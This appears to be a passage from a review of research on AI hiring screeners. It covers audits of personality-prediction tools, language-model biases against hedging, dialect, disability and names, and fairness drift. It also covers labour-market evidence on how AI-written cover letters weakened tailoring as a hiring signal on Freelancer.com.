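The tests described so far used language models in a simulated hiring task. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, audited two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both products used machine learning to infer a job seeker's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile, and scored traits such as dominance and steadiness. The researchers asked the more basic question of whether the same person got a similar score each time, not whether the scores predict job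 performance.

Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in computing and data science, most of whom supplied a résumé. They used each product to score two versions of the same material and calculated the rank correlation between the results. A correlation of 1 means both versions ranked the students in the same order. They took 0.90 as the minimum for a test that informs decisions about individuals, and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

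Crystal's scores for PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumés had correlations of 0.82 for dominance, 0.83 for influence, 0.91 for conscientiousness and 0.92 for steadiness. Some students' steadiness scores were roughly twice as high with the PDF, while others' were roughly half as high. Neither format had a general advantage. The researchers scored the PDFs four months before the text files, but a separate test found that Crystal's scores for identical résumés did not change over a month. The file format is therefore the more likely cause of the differences.

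Humantic AI's scores were stable between PDF and Word versions of a résumé, with correlations of at least 0.98. They were very unstable when the researchers added a link to the student's LinkedIn profile, with correlations ranging from 0.08 for extraversion to 0.69 for calculativeness. However, the runs with and without the link were about four months apart, and some students may have edited their LinkedIn profiles in between.

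When a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI appeared to take information from the profile and largely ignore the résumé. It also stored the connection between the LinkedIn page and the email address that appeared beside it. In tests with the researchers' own accounts, a later document that was blank except for that email address produced the same personality profile as the LinkedIn page. The researchers also changed the score that the product later gave to a LinkedIn profile by submitting a résumé that linked to it and included the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

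In this case, one submission changed how a commercial system handled the next, although stored records could explain that without any learning. Humantic AI also gave slightly different scores to a few identical résumés submitted one after the other. Rhea and colleagues suggest that the software may have had a random element or may have updated its model after every prediction. They could not tell which from outside, and neither company disclosed when it updated its models. The differences were tiny, and correlations over 31 days remained above 0.96. If a model does update continually, however, an auditor can't repeat an earlier test on the same version of the system.

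The findings are specific to two products as they worked in 2020 and 2021, and to a small group of technical students. The audit examined only the personality scores, so it does not show whether any employer rejected someone because of a file format.

### Repeating an audit over time

These audits measured screeners' sensitivity to presentation at particular moments, and none followed a screener through successive rounds of hiring and retraining. The feedback loop in the opening example requires this sensitivity, because a screener unaffected by the template could not pass on a preference for it. An employer would need to rerun the same matched résumés on every new version to detect drift in how much presentation affects the screener.

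Castleman and colleagues suggest repeating their test with newly posted jobs, so that model developers cannot have trained on the answers. But a drop in validity might then only mean that the new jobs were harder. Also testing the screener on a private set of résumés that never changes would show whether the screener or the jobs had changed.

The most recent of these audits date from 2025, and newer models could behave quite differently. Larger models were generally better at recognising the stronger candidate, but in the self-preference experiment they were also more biased towards their own prose. An employer that moves to a more capable model might therefore make its screening more valid but also introduce a new preference for style.

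Scores can differ even between two current versions of the same product. Webster found that Gemini's slow model rated the underqualified candidate's résumé nearly 30 points lower, on average, than its fast model. If an employer switched from the fast model to the slow one halfway through a hiring round, later applicants could score much lower than earlier ones with similar records.

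## Experiments on who is penalised when writing style counts

The audits in the previous section presented the same person's application in several ways. Among real applicants, writing style differs between groups. People who write in a second language, grew up speaking a stigmatised dialect, had less schooling or can't pay for a writing tool write differently, on average, from equally able competitors. Some disabilities also affect writing, and men and women phrase things slightly differently. A screener that rewards style can therefore disadvantage a group even if its data doesn't record who belongs to it.

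### Equal ability, unequal style

The linear example from the theory section, again with invented numbers, illustrates how large the effect might be. Two groups of applicants are the same size and have identical distributions of competence evidence. Within each group, style has a standard deviation of one and correlates 0.20 with competence evidence, but group A's average style is half a standard deviation above group B's. The employer interviews the top 10% of all applicants. As the weight on style rises to 0.28, the weight on competence evidence falls from 0.40 to 0.34, as before.

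| Weight on style | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 0.86 |
| 0.14 | 11.4% | 8.6% | 0.75 |
| 0.21 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 0.66 |
| 0.28 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 |

At a weight of 0.28, the groups' average scores differ by 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the averages are 0.29 standard deviations apart. This small gap produces a large relative difference in selection rates because the cut-off is far into the upper tail, where a small shift removes a large share of the people above it. The rates would be 56% and 44% if the employer interviewed half of all applicants, but 6.5% and 3.5% if it interviewed 5%, roughly the share that got past the résumé stage at the company Li and colleagues studied.

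The penalty means that an applicant with group B's average style needs about 0.4 standard deviations more evidence of competence to match the score of an applicant with group A's average style.

### Hedged answers and dropped articles

Hedging means softening a statement with words such as "I think", "perhaps" or "sort of". Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested whether language models score hedged answers lower in job interviews. They compiled 100 interview questions for software engineers and wrote a competent answer to each. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers to add hedges, and the researchers checked by hand that the content stayed the same. Seven models scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each model scored 20 simulated interviews in each style, with ten random questions per interview.

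Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, about 20% lower. (The paper's headline figure of 25.6% is the same gap as a share of the hedged score.) All seven models scored hedged answers lower, by between 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model and 1.30 for Llama-3.3-70B. On the scale the models used, where 3 meant "meets requirements", six of the seven gave confident answers an average score above 3, and all seven gave hedged answers an average below 3.

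Some of the paired answers differ in more than hedging. When asked how they balance several projects, the hedging candidate says they try to prioritise by urgency and keep track of deadlines, while the confident one says they use task-management tools. A strict interviewer could reasonably give the second answer credit for naming a method. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of hedging alone, though it is hard to say by how much.

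The experiment compared answers full of hedges with answers that had none, so the 0.67-point gap between them doesn't imply a gap of similar size between women and men. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which the difference in hedging was much smaller. Women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3, a difference of about 9%. The difference was larger for verbs such as "think" and "believe", at 11.0 against 7.0.

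In a second test, the researchers removed articles ("the" and "an") from the answers, as speakers of Korean and many Slavic languages often do in English. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently. The paper gives only p-values for this test, which depend on the number of answers and how much scores vary as well as on the size of the difference. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that some models react to a common trait of second-language English, but it doesn't show how much the trait would lower an applicant's score.

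### Dialect

Experiments have found the most consistent penalties for dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The same models described African Americans more favourably when a prompt named them openly, so a test that asked only about race would have missed the bias.

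Later models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models from nine organisations rated texts in both dialects. All 19 rated the African American English texts lower for hireability, by 0.31 points on average, and the difference remained significant for 14 of them after correcting for the number of tests. The gaps were larger for professional tone (0.77 points) and for how educated the writer seemed (0.69), and were significant in every model. Names affected the ratings much less consistently than dialect did.

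The way a screener presents applicants to the model may also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares speakers directly. It also reports that, contrary to earlier work, stating the dialect in the prompt often increased the penalty, so an employer can't assume that telling the model about an applicant's dialect will reduce it.

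Part of the penalty may come from the way developers train these models. A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and developers use its scores to adjust a language model's behaviour. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American texts, and often scored those texts below equivalents in mainstream English. A screener built on a language model trained this way could favour mainstream English even before the employer trains it on any applications.

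A dialect's prestige seems to matter separately from race. In a test of ten models that concerned housing rather than jobs, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative descriptions than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has high status in Nigeria, sometimes attracted better ones.

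Few people write a résumé in dialect, since most know that employers expect standard English. These results therefore apply more directly to chat-based screening, open-ended questions and interview transcripts than to résumés.

### Disability, gender and what anonymising leaves behind

Researchers studying disability bias have mostly varied facts and form fields instead of style. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* compared a résumé with a version that had four disability-related items added, less than 7% of the text, and identified a bias against the longer version. The 2024 paper also explains why matching such résumés is difficult. Deleting the word "disability" from an award's name may make the award look more prestigious, because more people could have competed for it.

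Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, kept gender, race, qualifications and experience the same and varied only the answer to a question about disability. The models consistently favoured applicants who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer can prevent this by hiding the answer from the screener, but that doesn't remove the effects of dyslexia on a cover letter.

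Deleting names and pronouns does not remove gender from a text either. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to identify people's occupations from online biographies, with and without names and pronouns. The true positive rate (the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies) still differed between men and women after the deletion, because the classifiers used other words as proxies. The differences also followed existing gender imbalances, so women tended to have lower true positive rates in occupations with few women.

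This disparity can compound. Suppose 20% of the people in an occupation are women, and a model recognises 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Women then make up 16% of those it recognises. If those people became the next pool and the recognition rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 12%.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) deals with a related problem, the subtle sociocultural markers that remain in anonymised résumés.

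### Names alone, and the reversal

The largest recent experiment on race, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), points in a different direction. It adapted a field experiment on Fortune 500 firms to test 14 language models. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model, with its randomness set to zero, answered "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone screen.

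GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points in the field experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by margins that are not significant after correction for multiple tests, and four showed no significant difference. The results for gender, which cover 13 models, are similar. The table shows five models. Positive numbers mean an advantage for White or male candidates.

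| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but the researchers did not test it, and their before-and-after comparison includes only one earlier model.

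A small net gap can also hide many individual reversals. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The White candidate got the call in about 1,460 of those, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the average.

Other studies of gender bias have found broadly similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It also describes a study in which models modestly favoured women, and cites another with a contrary result. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the task and on gendered language in the job description.

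The wording of a job advertisement can also affect racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used six models as recruiters and found that coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of candidates from all four racial groups, with large effects for the non-White groups. When the wording was inclusive, the models recommended White candidates less than the others. An employer could therefore reverse a bias by rewriting its job post.

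Not all systems from 2024 or later show the reversal. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert texts to lists of numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes the test as covering nine occupations. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the comparisons. That figure counts comparisons, not callbacks, so it isn't comparable with Gao and colleagues' 2.12 points, but the direction is the opposite of what they found in most chat models.

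These findings are consistent with the results on dialect. Gao's candidates were structured records of schools, grades and previous jobs, with no prose for a model to evaluate. A model could treat names equally and still penalise the way someone writes, much as the models in Hofmann's experiment responded differently to race and to dialect. An employer whose system passes an audit of names therefore learns very little about how much weight the system gives to writing style.

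### Recruiters who follow a biased recommendation

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a screening system's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people, who completed 1,526 simulated screening tasks. In each, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers had checked that the work histories were of similar quality, and they signalled race through names and memberships of student or ethnic organisations. Participants saw no recommendation, a neutral one, or one that moderately or severely favoured White or non-White candidates.

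The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time, whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes. Under severe bias, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by 13%. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor could be swayed by them.

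These results come closest to measuring λ, the theory section's symbol for how far recruiters follow the score. The severe recommendations moved from an even split to 100% for one group, and participants' choices moved from about 50% to as much as 90%, four fifths as far. That roughly corresponds to a λ of 0.8, which would turn any taste recruiters already have into a final weight five times as large. These participants had no racial preference, so a bias that entered by chance would eventually fade, but a bias built into a fixed language model would persist because the model adds it again in every round.

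The experiment probably overstates λ for ordinary hiring. The candidates were evenly matched, so following the recommendation did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and participants had no other good reason to prefer one person. People might rely less on the recommendation when candidates differ more clearly. Nobody has run the same test with a recommendation biased by writing style. Reviewers might follow such a recommendation at least as readily, because "better written" sounds like a proper reason to prefer someone.

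### Fair at launch, unfair later

An employer that tested the two-group screener at launch, when style had no weight, would have found a selection rate of 10% in both groups. After one update on data from an unusual quarter, the rates would be 12.5% and 7.5% with the same applicants. The launch test was correct, but its result does not apply to the updated model.

A change in applicants can have the same effect even if the screener stays the same. Suppose the weight on style stays at 0.07, but a paid writing tool bought mostly by group A widens the gap in style from half a standard deviation to a full one. Group B's rate then drops from 86% of group A's to 74%. Group A's advantage could be even greater if the tool and the screener use the same model, given the self-preference measured in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025).

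A change in who applies can also make a screener fail some fairness measures but not others. Equalised odds requires that capable applicants have the same chance of passing in each group, and that incapable applicants do too. A screener meets this requirement if, in both groups, it passes 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the rest. If half the applicants in each group are capable, both groups have a pass rate of 50%. Suppose a local factory then closes and many less-suitable people from group B apply, so that only 20% of that group's applicants are capable. Group B's pass rate falls to 32%. The screener still satisfies equalised odds, but selection rates are no longer equal. Precision is also unequal, because 80% of the people it passes from group A are capable, compared with 50% from group B.

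*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that if only the share of positive cases within groups changes, equalised odds carries over exactly, while some other measures can drift even for a fixed classifier.

The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) sets out when a gap between groups will stay the same in a new setting. A gap in selection rates stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each group does not change. A gap in error rates stays the same if the distribution does not change among the capable members of each group or among the incapable members. A new writing tool breaks both conditions, because capable people in a group now submit different text.

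A model that is fair when trained can also become unfair once people act on its predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show this in theory and in simulations for predictors used to prevent the outcome they predict, such as a loan default. In hiring, a firm might predict which recruits will struggle and give them mentors. If the mentoring works better for one group, the model's apparent errors will become unequal between groups although its scores have not changed. Mishler and Dalmasso found that many of these problems disappear if one defines fairness by what would have happened without the intervention, which is harder to observe.

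It is less clear how large such changes are in practice. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits on how much worse a fairness violation can become if the data shift by no more than a set amount. Its example uses income and demographic data for US states, where changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a hypothetical classifier less fair and less accurate. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) also warns that a model can satisfy a fairness requirement on its training data and severely violate it in use. None of these works followed a hiring system through successive updates.

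Equalised odds is the measure that holds up best when the applicant pool changes, but selective labels make it the hardest for employers to monitor. To check it, a firm would need to know how many of the people it rejected were capable, and it almost never does. By contrast, a firm can recalculate selection rates every month if it knows which group applicants belong to.

### When writing is part of the job

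Researchers disagree about which of these penalties are errors. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* argues that lower ratings of African American English for professional tone or education have no linguistic basis, since the dialect follows consistent grammatical rules, and that they reflect its low prestige. This argument is persuasive when a model infers that the writer is less intelligent or less educated. It is less decisive when a bank needs someone to write to customers in standard English. Even then, an informal message in dialect is weak evidence of how a person would write to customers, since many people use both varieties.

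Penalties for hedging are harder to judge. Kharchenko and colleagues argue that models should judge what candidates know, not how tentatively they express it. But their prompt asked the models to rate clarity, and one of the ten scoring categories was verbal communication, so part of the penalty may follow from the instructions. The instructions clearly don't explain all of it, because Llama-3.3-70B credited 7 of 11 confident candidates with at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedging ones. An employer may legitimately want engineers who speak confidently, but that doesn't justify giving hedging candidates a lower mark for their knowledge of databases.

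The value of a writing style also varies between jobs. Scientists hedge to show how far their evidence goes, and a research group might see a candidate who never hedges as careless. A screener that gave confident phrasing the same weight for every vacancy would be wrong for some of them, whatever the weight.

In the linear example, style deserves a positive weight if its correlation with performance stays above 0.08, the correlation that competence evidence already explains. For a copywriting job, the correlation might stay at 0.35 every year when managers who have never seen the applications rate the work. A weight of 0.28 would then be correct, and validity would stay at 0.49. Group B's selection rate would still be 7.5%, compared with 12.5% for the other group, but the groups would no longer be equally qualified on average, because writing is one of the qualifications.

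An employer could measure writing with a short task done under the same conditions by everyone. A résumé partly reflects access to help, and the task would depend less on who can pay for it. Someone working in a second language might still score lower, and whether that score should count depends on how much of the job consists of writing without an editor.

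## Labour-market data: what good writing signalled before and after AI tools

In April 2023, the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave many of its workers a button that wrote their cover letters for them. Before then, workers who tailored their letters closely to the job post had been more likely to win the job and to do it well. A year later, close tailoring no longer predicted good work, and employers gave it much less weight. Because the platform records applications, clicks and hires, economists could track this hiring proxy as it lost its predictive value. The employers were people reading letters, so any conclusion about automated screeners is an inference.

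### Why effort in writing can be informative

A cover letter can be informative even if it contains no facts about the applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carefully tailored letter is worth $10 to an applicant because it improves the chance of getting the job. A capable programmer sees at once what the client needs and writes the letter in $4 worth of time. A weak programmer has to look up half the terms, which takes $20 worth of time. Only the capable programmer will write one, so a client who knows nothing about programming can still tell the two apart.

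Economists call this a costly signal, an idea they trace to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. The signal works only if the cost differs between people. If the letter took $4 of everyone's time, everyone would write one, and if it took $20, nobody would. A tool destroys the signal if it cuts the cost to $1 for both programmers, or if it only brings the weak programmer's cost below $10.

The theory section described applicants who could polish their writing more easily because they had help, which made style a worse guide to ability. In Spence's argument, writing well is easier for more able applicants, which makes it a better guide. A free writing tool can reduce both differences, so its effect on hiring depends on which one mattered more.

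### Who could use the tool

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a task, and workers reply with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks applicants by a reputation score, which it calculates mainly from their past work and reviews on the site. Before offering anyone the job, the employer can start a private chat with some of the applicants. Researchers count this chat as a callback.

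*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed about 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in PHP programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The AI Bid Writer launched on 19 April without advance notice. With one click, it wrote a letter based on the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on the $8.95-a-month Plus plan or a higher plan could use it. Employers could not see a worker's plan or whether the tool had written a letter. Nearly two thirds of the workers with access tried the tool, and 16.8% of all bids after the launch came from it.

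Cui and colleagues measured tailoring with TF–IDF, one of the keyword formulas that Chen and Xiao tested as screeners. They used it to give each letter a score from 0 to 1, about the same score that a keyword-matching screener would have given it. Before the launch, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was associated with a 17% higher chance of winning the job, after controlling for the worker's price and reputation.

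### Separating the tool from GPT-4

Workers with access were not a random sample. Before the launch, they made 19 bids per active week, compared with two for workers without access, and they had better reputations. Cui and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed. As an invented example, if tailoring rose by 0.05 among workers with access and by 0.03 among the others, the estimated effect of access would be 0.02. The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This comparison included only workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access stayed the same, which left 18,248 workers and 2.44 million bids.

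OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, five weeks before the launch. If workers on the better plans were also quicker to use GPT-4, their letters would have improved more even without the platform's tool. Cui and colleagues allowed the two groups to respond differently to GPT-4, but had to assume that this response settled within a month. Workers may well have taken longer to discover what GPT-4 could do.

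Under this assumption, access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, while using it raised tailoring by 1.31. The effect of access was much smaller because workers with access wrote most of their letters without the tool. The tailoring result is fairly secure, since it remained statistically significant even when the researchers allowed the groups' trends to diverge after the launch by 38% more than the largest difference seen beforehand.

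The result for callbacks is much weaker. Access raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate. Adjusting for one confounder, GPT-4, roughly halved the estimate from 0.78 points. The adjusted estimate was not robust to plausible departures from parallel trends, and Cui and colleagues describe it as suggestive.

Access to the tool increased tailoring most among workers who had previously written generic letters. For workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average, access had about half the effect. The tool therefore substituted for a skill that had helped employers tell workers apart.

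### How employers responded

Before the AI tool launched, each additional 0.1 of tailoring was associated with a 0.37 percentage point increase in the chance of a callback. After the launch, the increase was 0.18 points, which is 51.8% smaller. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Cui and colleagues describe these as changes in correlation, but the figures are regression coefficients that control for price and reputation.

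Letters written without the tool also lost value:

| Letters | Rise in callback chance per 0.1 of tailoring (points) | Change from before the launch | Change in the link with job offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 0.38 | – | – |
| After, without the tool | 0.24 | −36% | −78% |
| After, with the tool | 0.11 | −70% | −122% |

The larger drop for letters from the tool suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them. But employers also became more sceptical of tailored letters in general, and workers who still wrote their own benefited less from doing so. Some of the letters in the middle row may have come from ChatGPT, but the platform's data don't record which ones.

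These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, without a control group of unaffected employers, so they are weaker evidence about the tool itself than the estimate for tailoring. The drop began in the first month after the launch, which is consistent with the tool causing it, but the general spread of ChatGPT could have contributed. Beyond what the other factors explained, tailoring explained only 0.028% of the variation in callbacks before the launch and 0.010% afterwards.

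Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for employers who had not. Few could have learned to do this from disappointing hires, because most employers on the site hire for one-off projects. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers knew what applications used to look like and noticed the change. Newer employers could have heard about ChatGPT or seen an unusual number of polished letters.

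### The move towards reputation

As tailoring lost influence, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. The link between reputation and job offers did not change significantly, so the shift seems to have affected whom employers chose to talk to. Employers may have looked for evidence that a writing tool could not produce, or they may have relied more on the platform's default ranking of workers, which depends on the same score.

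Cui and colleagues point out that either explanation favours established workers. A newcomer has few or no reviews but could once compensate with a good letter. The researchers do not report whether newcomers won fewer jobs, so this is a likely consequence rather than a finding.

Across the market, the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed about the same, as did average bids and winning bids. Employers may have replaced one useful signal with another, or they may have filled jobs at the same rate and price with somewhat worse workers, which these figures might not show. The data end five months after the launch, and Cui and colleagues call their conclusions about welfare preliminary.

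Freelancer.com also makes it unusually easy for employers to switch from cover letters to reviews, because the site shows every worker's reviews. An employer hiring school leavers has no comparable information to use when cover letters stop being informative.

### What tailored proposals said about the work

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the same platform over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs and divided the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They also measured tailoring differently, using a language model to answer nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. Questions about tailoring counted twice as much as those about general quality, and a proposal almost identical to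 another by the same worker scored zero on tailoring. Each proposal received a signal score from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in this score as much as a $26 reduction in the worker's bid, which was a lot for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In data from after March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth about $15. The value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from roughly $9 to $3, because the scores had become more spread out.

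Proposals in the later data differed more from one another than before, but the differences were less informative. This wider spread conflicts with a common explanation for the loss of information, that AI makes all applications look alike. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers could still tell proposals apart but had stopped valuing what distinguished them.

Galdin and Silbert's click data suggest why. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. Proposals that took longer scored higher, even when compared with others by the same person. Time spent also predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals from the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work in the later data, but employers could no longer infer how long a worker had spent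 from how well the proposal fitted the post.

Before ChatGPT, each extra point of signal among hired workers was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star completion. After March 2024, the estimate was almost exactly zero. The later sample had far fewer hires (1,659 against 8,185), but its margin of error, about half a percentage point either way, still rules out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. Because outcomes are observed only for hired workers, these figures have a selective-labels problem, which Galdin and Silbert argue probably makes the earlier relationship look weaker than it was.

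Effort was also still associated with job offers in Cui and colleagues' data. Workers submitted over three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the extra editing did not necessarily cause the difference.

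### Simulating a market without letters

The most widely quoted result from Galdin and Silbert's study comes from a simulation. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and fitted it to the data. They then removed all written signals and calculated whom employers would hire on price and observable traits alone. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and the number of jobs filled fell by 1.5%.

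Able workers lost out because employers could no longer recognise them and because they tended to have higher costs, which kept them from winning jobs by bidding less. Reputation did little to help, because observable traits explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability.

The 3% figure is relevant to whether reputation can replace writing, but it depends on the model. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and the time they spent applying, rather than observing it directly. They assumed that effort is easier for able people. If some people write quickly for other reasons, such as fluent English, the model's estimates of ability may partly reflect those reasons instead. However, the reputation score predicted five-star completion among hired workers before and after ChatGPT.

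The simulation also goes further than what happened on the platform, where employers still placed some value on tailored proposals in 2024. Its market-wide forecasts are hard to check against the data. The average winning bid fell by about 5% between the two periods, but the average of all bids fell by nearly as much, and applications per job more than doubled. Any of several changes since 2021 could have lowered the winning bid. The 19% and 14% are best read as estimates of what employers would lose if writing carried no information and everything else stayed the same.

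### When AI help reveals skill

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that whether AI help makes applications less informative depends on who benefits most from it. In the paper's model, an applicant's pitch reflects effort, expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. The important quantity is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more than novices.

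One of their charts uses simple values for the other quantities: expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the evaluator's average squared error is 0.50. With AI, it becomes

1 − (1 + c)² / (4 + 2c)

where c is the covariance. If the boost is unrelated to expertise (c = 0), the error rises to 0.75, because the boost acts as extra noise. If experts gain much more (c = 1), the error falls to 0.33. The break-even point is about 0.62, a correlation of 0.44 between expertise and the boost. AI help that favours experts only slightly still makes screening less accurate.

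Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who evaluated them. Half of the experiment concerned jobs in data science and management consulting, and the other half start-ups. Each writer pitched once in a field they had worked in and once in a field they had not, then revised both pitches with ChatGPT available. Evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT and estimated whether each writer had real experience.

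Access to ChatGPT made the evaluators' judgements 4% to 9% less accurate. The pitches improved, but novices gained slightly more than experts. The evaluators also became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. The estimated covariance was −0.012, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.072).

Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices and made evaluators more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts can direct ChatGPT better because they know their field's English terms, even if their general English is poor. The tool reduced the language penalty described in the previous section and made these applicants' expertise easier to see. An employer that banned AI help to protect the value of cover letters could therefore judge these applicants less accurately.

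The participants were paid online volunteers, not job seekers. In a podcast episode named after the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin questioned whether people working for $12 an hour included any real experts. Cowgill replied that the model requires only that some writers know more than others, and agreed that the study is a proof of concept. He also suggested that AI tends to help weaker applicants more when a task has a low ceiling, because strong applicants are already close to it. A short cover letter probably has a lower ceiling than a take-home data analysis.

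### Better letters, but not always more interviews

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) reports an experiment with 137 students recruited at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. Each student wrote a cover letter for a graduate job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half could use ChatGPT after a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts. Recruiters from the four companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

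ChatGPT raised the average grade by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained the most, but it did not raise the likelihood of an interview. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, while ChatGPT mainly improved generic passages. It reduced grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Because the sample is small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time, and current models may be better at writing about motivation.

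In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Telling them which letters had involved ChatGPT made no difference on average, but it did make them more favourable to the best letters written without it. When they were not told, recruiters identified AI help no better than chance. Good writers might therefore benefit from proving that they had not used AI, if there were a reliable way to do so.

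An earlier trial of writing help had more favourable results. In 2021, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave a random group of job seekers on an online platform a tool that corrected spelling and grammar but did not write text. Cui and colleagues report that the tool improved workers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied. Speaking from memory in the podcast, Cowgill said the ratings were too imprecise to rule out worse hires.

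This result is compatible with the collapse of tailoring as a signal on Freelancer.com, because the two tools changed different things. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain that the 2021 tool made short résumés of about 70 words clearer, and that only a fifth of the workers came from English-speaking countries. Correcting spelling mistakes helps employers read the evidence of competence. The AI Bid Writer also supplied tailoring, which employers had taken as evidence that the worker had read the post. A screener that penalised spelling mistakes would have become fairer when workers used the 2021 tool, while one that rewarded tailoring would have become less accurate when they used the AI Bid Writer.

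### What a screener would have learned

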